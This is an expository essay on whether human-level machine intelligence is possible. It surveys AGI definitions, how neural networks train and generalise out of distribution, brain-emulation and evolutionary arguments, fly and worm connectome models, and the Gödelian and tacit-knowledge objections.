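# Whether human-level machine intelligence is known to be possible, and what neural networks show about generalising beyond their training data

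## What has to be shown, and how a trained network works

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine's ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People who study or sell AI disagree about whether anyone has shown it to be possible. Some say the human brain proves that it is, because the brain is a physical object that thinks. Others say no machine can reach human-level intelligence, however large or well trained. Still others say AI has already reached it. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally believed his company had done so, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026). Sceptics of the current technology say that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, have shown skill only on material resembling what they trained on.

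Some of these views are compatible. A person can believe that the brain proves human-level machine intelligence is possible and also that neural networks are nowhere near it. People disagree partly because they use "intelligence" and "possible" to mean different things.

### What counts as human-level

A machine with human-level intelligence across domains is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Authors have since disagreed about whether an AGI must also learn efficiently, act on its own or have a body.

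Whether a model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) can depend on the definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities worth ten points each and tested two OpenAI models, both now old. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. By early 2026, four professors at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) had concluded that models of roughly that generation were already AGI. Their standard, as Erika Johnson summarises it for the university, was breadth across many domains and strong performance within them. They did not require perfection, a body or a humanlike way of working. The two groups could agree on nearly every fact about what the models did and still disagree about whether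 a system that lacks one kind of memory can be AGI.

Other definitions of AGI use different criteria. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind a well-known series of puzzle tests, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort published definitions by whether they require a machine to *do* tasks or to *learn* to do them. A machine with a lot of stored knowledge might do many tasks well but still fail a test of learning new ones.

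In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points to that 69-year gap as a sign of how much estimates depend on definitions. A further problem, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes, is that many definitions come from the companies whose products they would be used to judge.

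*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and rejects the term "human-level" altogether, arguing that humans differ so much in ability, schooling and tools that it has no fixed reference point. That is a fair objection to loose use of the term, but a weaker one when the comparison group and tests are specified. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then placing the machine within the spread of their scores on each of ten mental faculties. Scoring above the 99th percentile on all ten would be a much stronger result than scoring above the median on all ten. Some cases would still be borderline, but others would be clearly above or below human level.

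### Possible, buildable, built

Something is possible in principle if it is consistent with logic and the laws of physics. It is possible in practice if people could build it with the time, data, energy and knowledge they could have. Something can be possible in principle but far from possible in practice. For example, no law of physics forbids a table of the best move in every legal chess position, but there are more than 10^44 such positions by the usual estimate, so nobody will compile one.

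People switch between these senses without noticing. Goldfeder and colleagues report an exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk defended the generality of the human brain, arguing that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a person, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because the first is about what the brain could learn in principle and the second is about what a person can do in practice.

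One working example is enough to show that human-level intelligence is possible in principle. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence", but extending the conclusion from brains to machines takes a further argument from known science. That argument could show, for instance, that everything relevant in a brain follows laws that a computer can simulate, and it is only as strong as its weakest scientific premise. To show that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, one would have to prove that some human ability is beyond every machine. No number of failed attempts to build such a machine would prove this.

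A finished machine would also prove that human-level machine intelligence is possible in practice. Without one, people have to forecast from costs and trends whether it can be built.

The claim that human-level machine intelligence has already been achieved is about a particular machine, so it needs a definition, a human baseline and a test. The test questions should be new to the machine. Burnell and colleagues ask for private questions, because a system that has seen the solutions may score well without being generally intelligent. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that no test is generally accepted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it spreads through the economy, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

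Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes and deliberately ignore how it does so. But much of the sceptical case is about how systems work, so assessing that case requires some idea of what happens inside a network.

### A small network, worked by hand

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph or codes for pieces of text, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer consists of units called neurons, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as "loosely inspired" by the ones in brains. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight, and a weight matrix is the table of weights between one layer and the next.

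Take a layer with two inputs, $x = (1, 2)$, and this weight matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to one unit. The unit multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds up the results:

- first unit: $2 \times 1 + (-3) \times 2 = -4$
- second unit: $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$

The layer then applies a simple rule called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone, so its output is $(0, 2)$. With the inputs swapped to $(2, 1)$, the sums would be 1 and 2.5, and the ReLU would leave both unchanged. (Real layers usually add a constant to each sum as well.) The network needs a ReLU or a similar nonlinear step between layers because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by a third. Without such a step, a hundred layers could do no more than one.

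Training starts with more or less random weights and improves them. Suppose the network's final answer is the sum of the two outputs, $0 + 2 = 2$, and the right answer for this example is 3. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the answer is, such as the squared error, which here is $(2 - 3)^2 = 1$.

Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. For the two weights in the second row, the slopes are $-2$ and $-4$, so raising either one lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05, from each weight, so the 1 becomes 1.1 and the 0.5 becomes 0.7. The second unit now gives $1.1 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 2 = 2.5$, and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.25. The weights in the first row don't change, because the ReLU has set that unit's output to zero and a slight change in those weights would leave it at zero. Training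 a large model means repeating this step many times, over billions of weights and a vast number of examples.

A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind that is first trained to predict the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. Developers call this stage pretraining, and for the largest models it takes weeks or months.

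Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This complicates any claim about what a model "has seen", because its training material now includes its own answers, which no person wrote.

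Most leading models are transformers, which add a way to combine information from different pieces of a text. In "the cat sat down because it was tired", the meaning of "it" depends on "cat". For each piece of text, the network uses three learned matrices to compute three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "it" with the keys of "it" and the words before it, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions, so "cat" might supply most of the blend. Engineers call this attention. An ordinary layer much like the one above follows, and the pair repeats many times. The learned matrices are the same for every text, but the network computes the shares afresh each time, so it can combine words in ways that depend on the sentence even though its weights are fixed.

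The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Tablan (2026) writes in *Learning on the Job* that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) which solves a hard request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow". *SoftModel* (2026) adds that the layout of the connections is frozen too, and that ordinary training never changes it. A model with frozen weights can still use whatever is in the text it is reading, including worked examples, and the harness (the software around the model) can keep notes for it. Tablan gave frozen models an external memory that reduced each episode to written rules. Their success rates rose as the memory filled, while the rates of the same models without it stayed flat. Whether that is learning in the sense that matters for AGI depends on the definition.

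### New examples and new kinds of example

Suppose an animal shelter uses its own photographs to train a network to tell cats from dogs. Of the photographs, 95% show animals by day and 5% by night, and none shows a hairless cat. The training distribution is the pattern of probabilities that produces such photographs. Before training, the shelter sets aside some of the photographs at random, and later it tests the network on them. This held-out test is in-distribution because the photographs, though new to the network, come from the same source in the same proportions.

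Now the shelter installs a camera that works only at night. Its pictures are out-of-distribution (OOD), because the proportions have changed, yet every one of them is of a sort that the old source could have produced. They lie within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of all inputs it can produce at all. A hairless cat lies outside the support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) reserves the word extrapolation for this last situation, where the test goes beyond the support, and that usage is worth keeping. (The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning use toads as the intruders among the cats and dogs, but a network that can only reply "cat" or "dog" has no right answer to give about a toad. About a hairless cat it has.)

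Ordinary learning theory covers only the held-out test. Its standard guarantee carries the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In the version that *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) sets out, the training examples and the test example come independently from one unknown distribution, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner's error on that distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. In the simplest case the learner picks, from a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, one that fits all the training examples, and the list contains a perfect rule. Then this many examples are enough:

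$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With a million candidate rules, 369 photographs give 99% confidence of an error no higher than 5%. That is remarkably few photographs, but the guarantee allows all the errors to fall on one kind of picture. A rule that is right about every daytime picture and wrong about every night-time one has an error of exactly 5%, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it fails on every picture from the new camera.

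The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that the guarantees break down when new data come from a different distribution. It adds that acting on a prediction can itself change the distribution, as when operators reroute traffic because of a forecast of congestion on a network link. The problem is worse for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, because no number of training examples reveals their labels. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that in some settings, for every learner there is a target rule it fails to learn.

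A network could still succeed on hairless cats, but its success would have to come from something besides the data. Suppose the training data are three points where the output equals the input, at 1, 2 and 3. The rules $y = x$ and $y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ both fit these points perfectly. At $x = 4$ the first gives 4 and the second gives 10, and nothing in the data favours either. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit equally well. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, among other things. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) reports from earlier work that extrapolation depends strongly on inductive bias. If its bias happens to suit the world, a learner can be right far from its training data. Otherwise, it can be wrong just beyond the training examples even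 if it fits all of them.

Anyone can check what the training set contained in the case of the shelter's photographs, but it is hard to say what would count as out-of-distribution for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and works around it by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories. The researchers expected these stories to be free of typing errors, so they could be nearly certain that the model had never been trained on one. They then added typing errors to the test stories, one per word, in as many of the words as they chose.

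## The argument that the human brain already proves it possible

The claim that the brain settles the matter usually rests on an argument like this:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. The brain produces human intelligence.
3. Whatever the brain does to produce it, people could in principle compute, or copy in an artificial system.
4. So a machine could have human-level intelligence.

Few scientists dispute the first two premises. Brain injuries, anaesthetics and other drugs change what a person can think, and nobody has found a process in the brain that breaks the laws of physics.

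The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which people defend in two ways. Some argue that the brain is computable, meaning that a computer could work out step by step what a brain would do. Others argue that what matters is how the parts of a brain affect one another, so parts made of something else could do the same job. This second defence leaves room for machines that are not computers. In its weakest form it is almost trivial, because an artificial brain that people assembled cell by cell from ordinary chemicals would presumably think. But that would not show whether computer chips could think, so most of the dispute is about computability.

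### What a computer could simulate

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined precisely what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions cover everything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It is not about brains or physics. The *physical* Church-Turing thesis is the much stronger claim that a computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy.

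A simple model of a neuron shows what "whatever accuracy one likes" means. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, the voltage steadily leaks away, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. Suppose a steady input would eventually hold the voltage $V$ at 20 millivolts above its resting level, and the neuron stays below its threshold. Then

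$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{20 - V}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$, here 20 milliseconds, sets the speed of the leak. Starting from zero, the exact voltage after 20 milliseconds is 12.64. A computer moves in jumps, each time adding the slope multiplied by the length of the jump. With two jumps of 10 milliseconds it gets 15, which is poor. With jumps of 1 millisecond it gets 12.83, and with jumps of a tenth of a millisecond 12.66.

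Real neurons are far more complicated, and tiny errors can grow, so a simulation would drift away from the particular brain it started from. But a small change, such as a slightly different breakfast, would also alter the course of the real brain's activity without making the person less intelligent. The simulation only has to do the sort of thing a brain would do. Chance events in the brain are no great obstacle either, since a computer with a source of random numbers can draw outcomes with the right probabilities.

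The physical thesis is a conjecture about the laws of nature, so logic alone cannot prove it. The evidence for it is that the known laws have so far allowed such simulations. Even if it is true, a simulation could be too slow to run in practice. Simulating 300 interacting quantum particles by the most direct method can require keeping track of $2^{300}$ numbers, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument from the brain requires only part of the thesis, namely that the processes that matter for thinking are computable.

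### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into a prediction. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, AI will exist before long.

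Emulating a brain here means simulating its inner workings in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. "Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include a nuclear war or a decision not to build such a machine.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis, though he doesn't use the name. It supports the claim that emulating a brain is possible in principle, but a human brain contains something like $10^{26}$ atoms, and nobody expects to simulate them all one by one. For emulation to arrive "before long", a much coarser simulation has to be good enough, perhaps one of neurons and their connections. For the timing, he relies on the general progress of science and technology,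 which is weaker support.

Part of this reasoning dates back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which Turing considered the objection that a nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. He replied that someone questioning the two from another room could not use this difference to tell them apart. If asked for the value of pi, a continuous machine might give slightly varying answers, and a digital one could imitate it by choosing among nearby values at random, with suitable probabilities.

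One objection Chalmers considers, held by the physicist Roger Penrose, is that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. If the brain exploits some non-computable quantum process, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. The argument would then still support the conclusion that a machine could have human-level intelligence, but not that an ordinary computer could.

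Others accept that the emulation would behave like a person but deny that it would understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. That seems right if human-level intelligence is defined as the ability to do tasks, because a simulated calculator still gets sums right, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

He leaves open the objection that something nonphysical might influence the brain in a way nobody could emulate. He finds little evidence for it, but does not consider the matter "entirely settled".

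### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is based on evolution and does not depend on copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so he argues that people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Turing had suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who found a weakness could think of a change to fix it.

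The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, all intelligent observers will find that it evolved on their own planet, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no one to observe them. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that humans evolved may reveal very little about how hard intelligence is to produce.

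The objection challenges the inference that we can build intelligence because evolution produced it. It doesn't challenge the claim that building it is possible in principle, because intelligence arose by physical means, even if it did so on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets.

How much it weakens that step depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom explain the question with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten, and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

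Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many people, which favours tails by 100 to 1 before she learns her room number. Learning the number favours heads by the same factor, so she ends at fifty-fifty.

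Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should keep this conclusion even if the biological evidence favoured the opposite one by a trillion trillion to one. They must also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave that idea any chance to begin with. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but an argument that no discovery in biology could realistically change is an awkward basis for a forecast about engineering.

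If we use only the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that the selection effect did not guarantee. Observers were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lines of descent. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. This independent evolution of the same ability, called convergent evolution, suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extraordinarily hard.

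Shulman and Bostrom note limits to this argument. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems as we know them may have needed great luck to evolve. The workings of an octopus's brain might not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program does not scale up into a mathematician. Human-level intelligence has also appeared only once on Earth, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

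Their other line of evidence is timing. Call a step in evolution "hard" if, on average, it would take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through $n$ such steps in time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that succeed by time $t$ is about

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, if about a billion years remain. With seven hard steps, only $0.8^7$, or 21%, of the planets that evolve human-level intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and very likely at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

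That is useful evidence against a long chain of lucky accidents, but it puts no limit on how unlikely any single step was. On planets where intelligence does evolve, the timing would be much the same whether a step had odds of one in $10^{1000}$ or one in a hundred. The physicist Brandon Carter had used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves early in a planet's habitable life, and we do not. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, the match between two unrelated timescales would be a coincidence. The remaining possibility is that it usually takes far longer, and we come from one of the few planets where it happened in time.

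Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible. That seems fair, though under the self-sampling assumption the argument raises it only moderately.

### Running evolution again

Suppose intelligence was not especially hard to evolve. One could then try to recreate it by brute force, breeding simulated creatures on a computer and keeping the cleverest. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the cost. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at a time. Giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, makes $10^{24}$, and they allow ten times that to cover all other animals. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations for each second of its life. The total is

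$$10^{25} \times 10^9 \times 10^3 = 10^{37} \text{ calculations per second.}$$

They give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, depending on how detailed the model of neurons is. (Their least demanding neuron model seems to give $10^{34}$ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached $10^{16}$. Computers were then improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would reach only the bottom of the range.

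Evolution was also an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could avoid most of this waste, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, a range wide enough to include both hopeless and feasible projects. The brute-force version of the argument is therefore weak, which leaves the vaguer idea that human engineers could probably solve a problem that evolution solved.

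### Worms and flies

Emulating a brain avoids the need to search for a design, since evolution has already produced one. But as of 2026, nobody has emulated any animal's whole brain in a way that reproduces everything the animal does.

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is the obvious animal to start with when modelling a brain. Biologists published a map of its wiring, or connectome, in 1986, after 15 years of work. In 2026, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* still proposed the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a whole brain from its molecules and wiring up.

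*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the main partial models so far. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls but does not reproduce the real worm's learning or its ability to find its way by smell and temperature. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects a brain model to a simulated body and surroundings, so that what the worm senses affects how it moves. It can zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its builders adjusted the connection strengths until the activity looked right.

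The wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs. It shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often did not travel as expected from the map. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to cells they are not directly connected to, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included the most important family of these, the neuropeptides. No one has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, so a modeller cannot fully check a model against the real worm.

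Progress with the fruit fly has been faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

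The best evidence that such a map captures something real comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024). The model is very crude. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of each connection is the number of contacts between the two neurons, with a plus or minus sign for exciting or inhibiting, multiplied by a single constant that the researchers found by trial and error (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it still correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would set off feeding movements, and experiments on living flies confirmed this. For these circuits at least, much of the chemistry does not seem to matter, which is modest support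 for independence from the material.

In March 2026 the head of the company Eon Systems announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that this brain model was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed the fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Two days later *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) gave a more sober account and left out the 91% figure. Signals from a few neurons in the brain model determined when the body turned, groomed or fed. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, controlled the legs. The team had set by hand how strongly the brain signals affected the body, the fly's vision had little effect on its behaviour, and learning was largely missing.

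The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body like this could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. That is a good reason to ignore the video as evidence about the brain model, but the objection does not apply to the earlier predictions about feeding, which researchers checked against living flies. Similar demonstrations followed the release of the male connectome, including a fly brain that appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. According to Mineault, the creator of that demonstration said it worked on only one song and made little use of what the fly could see.

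Even a complete emulation of a fly's brain would leave emulation of a human brain a long way off. A fly's wiring varies little between individuals and accounts for much of its behaviour, while a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece anyone has mapped connection by connection is about a cubic millimetre. But the obstacles are missing measurements and, for large brains, too little computer memory. Nobody working on the worm or the fly has found a neuron that physics cannot explain, so the slow progress is hardly evidence that emulation is impossible in principle.

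The human brain is strong evidence that some other physical system could be as intelligent as a person. Anyone who denies this has to say which step in the brain's workings no machine could carry out. The brain is much weaker evidence that any particular way of building such a machine would work. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but people who tried to fly by flapping strapped-on wings still fell. Large language models do not copy the brain or repeat evolution, so whether their method can reach human-level intelligence has to be judged from what the models do.

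## Arguments that no machine can reach human-level intelligence

Sceptics have named several things that they say brains can do and no machine could: see that certain mathematical statements are true, use skills that nobody can put into words, cope with a world too complex for mathematics, and learn to behave like a person without taking an impossibly long time.

These arguments differ in how much they would rule out. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models by why the models are supposed to fail. A task is uncomputable if no step-by-step procedure can perform it, however long it runs. It is intractable if procedures exist but take impossibly long on large cases. It is unlearnable if a fast program for it exists but no learner could find that program from a feasible amount of data. No digital computer can perform an uncomputable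 task, but unlearnability rules out only machines that must learn the task from data. A programmer might still write the program by hand.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 shows the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could list everything that follows from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

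Gödel showed how to build, for any consistent formal system $S$ that covers basic arithmetic, a true sentence $G$ that $S$ cannot prove. $G$ is a statement about whole numbers that, through a numerical code, is equivalent to "$S$ does not prove this sentence". If $S$ proved $G$, it could also verify that this proof exists and so prove that $G$ is false, which would make $S$ inconsistent. A consistent $S$ therefore does not prove $G$. Since $G$ is equivalent to that statement, $G$ is true.

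Lucas's reasoning, which Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a person's mathematical ability is equivalent to some machine, which proves exactly the theorems of a formal system $S$.
2. There is a true sentence $G$ that $S$ cannot prove.
3. The person can see that $G$ is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the two are not equivalent after all.
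5. The same reasoning works for every machine.

Penrose also gave a version about computer programs that never stop. Number all the programs that take a single number as input. Let $A$ be a procedure that captures every method mathematicians have for showing that a program runs forever. Given the numbers $q$ and $n$, $A$ stops only if it has established that program $q$ runs forever on input $n$, and it is never wrong. If $A$ is always given the same number twice, it becomes a program with a single input, so it is on the list, say at number $k$.

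Running program $k$ on the input $k$ is the same as running $A$ to check whether program $k$ runs forever on $k$. If this run stopped, $A$ would have reported that it never stops, which would be false. So it runs forever. We have just worked this out, but $A$ cannot report it, because it would have to stop to do so. Penrose concludes that $A$ did not capture all our methods, and that no program could.

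Roger Penrose's argument applies to digital computers but doesn't rule out every machine. *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021) explains that Penrose believes people can solve problems no Turing machine can solve, and that quantum computers would not help because they can compute only what ordinary computers can, though sometimes much faster. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose accepts that human thought could be some other kind of computation. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a device that uses that kind of computation too.

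The standard reply is that people can see only that *if* $S$ is consistent, then $G$ is true. But $S$ can prove that too. The person knows something the machine cannot prove only if they also know that $S$ is consistent, and by another of Gödel's theorems $S$ cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, mention a close relative, Löb's theorem, which informally means that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. If the person is equivalent to the machine, knowing that $S$ is consistent means knowing that their own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. In Penrose's version, the corresponding assumption is that $A$ is never wrong.

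It is hard to see how anyone could know this. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that such errors can be corrected, and that his argument is about what mathematicians could in principle establish beyond doubt. But then his argument is that an ideal mathematician who never makes a lasting mistake could outdo every computer, and nobody has shown that human brains are equivalent to such a mathematician.

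Being able to see a truth that another system cannot reach also doesn't necessarily show greater intelligence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can assert it consistently, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. This doesn't make everyone else cleverer than Lucas, or show that he is a machine and the rest of us are not.

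To build $G$, a person would also need the full specification of the machine they are supposed to be, and nobody has one for a human brain. We could all be machines without knowing which ones. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas did. He held that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems of arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve, and the theorem does not settle which.

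*Paradigms for computation* treats computers' growing skill at mathematics as a sign that Lucas and Penrose were wrong. That is suggestive, but their argument does not rule out a program that proves hard theorems from accepted axioms. A more basic problem is that their argument, even if it worked, would show only that machines cannot recognise one peculiar kind of truth about themselves. A machine with that limitation could still do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do. Penrose thinks the missing ability is part of understanding in general, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe that.

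### Skills that nobody can put into words

When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), most AI researchers were building programs that stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus thought very little human intelligence worked this way, and he argued from ordinary skills such as driving. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver sees what the situation requires and does it, often without being able to explain how.

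Adding more rules doesn't help much, because rules need interpreting. To follow the rule "Keep a safe distance", a driver needs some idea of what distance is safe in rain, or behind a lorry with a loose load. Separate rules for each of these cases would need interpreting too. Dreyfus held that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some features of a situation stand out.

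Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. He was less successful when he drew conclusions about what machines could do from how people do things. Chess was one of his main examples of a game that experts play by intuition, but in 1997 a computer beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of positions, a method nothing like a human player's.

The computer scientist Peter Denning made a new version of the case in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). The mistake, in his view, was Turing's belief that human intelligence could exist without a body, and therefore in software. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of the book, lists five areas of what he calls tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His reasoning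 is roughly this:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions in some physical code.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, because people cannot explain how it works and do not know what to measure in the body to reveal it.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. So computers cannot have human-level intelligence.

As evidence, Denning cites Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, but Denning judges that these still fell short of an expert's background knowledge. His other example is a violinist who plays beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how to do it.

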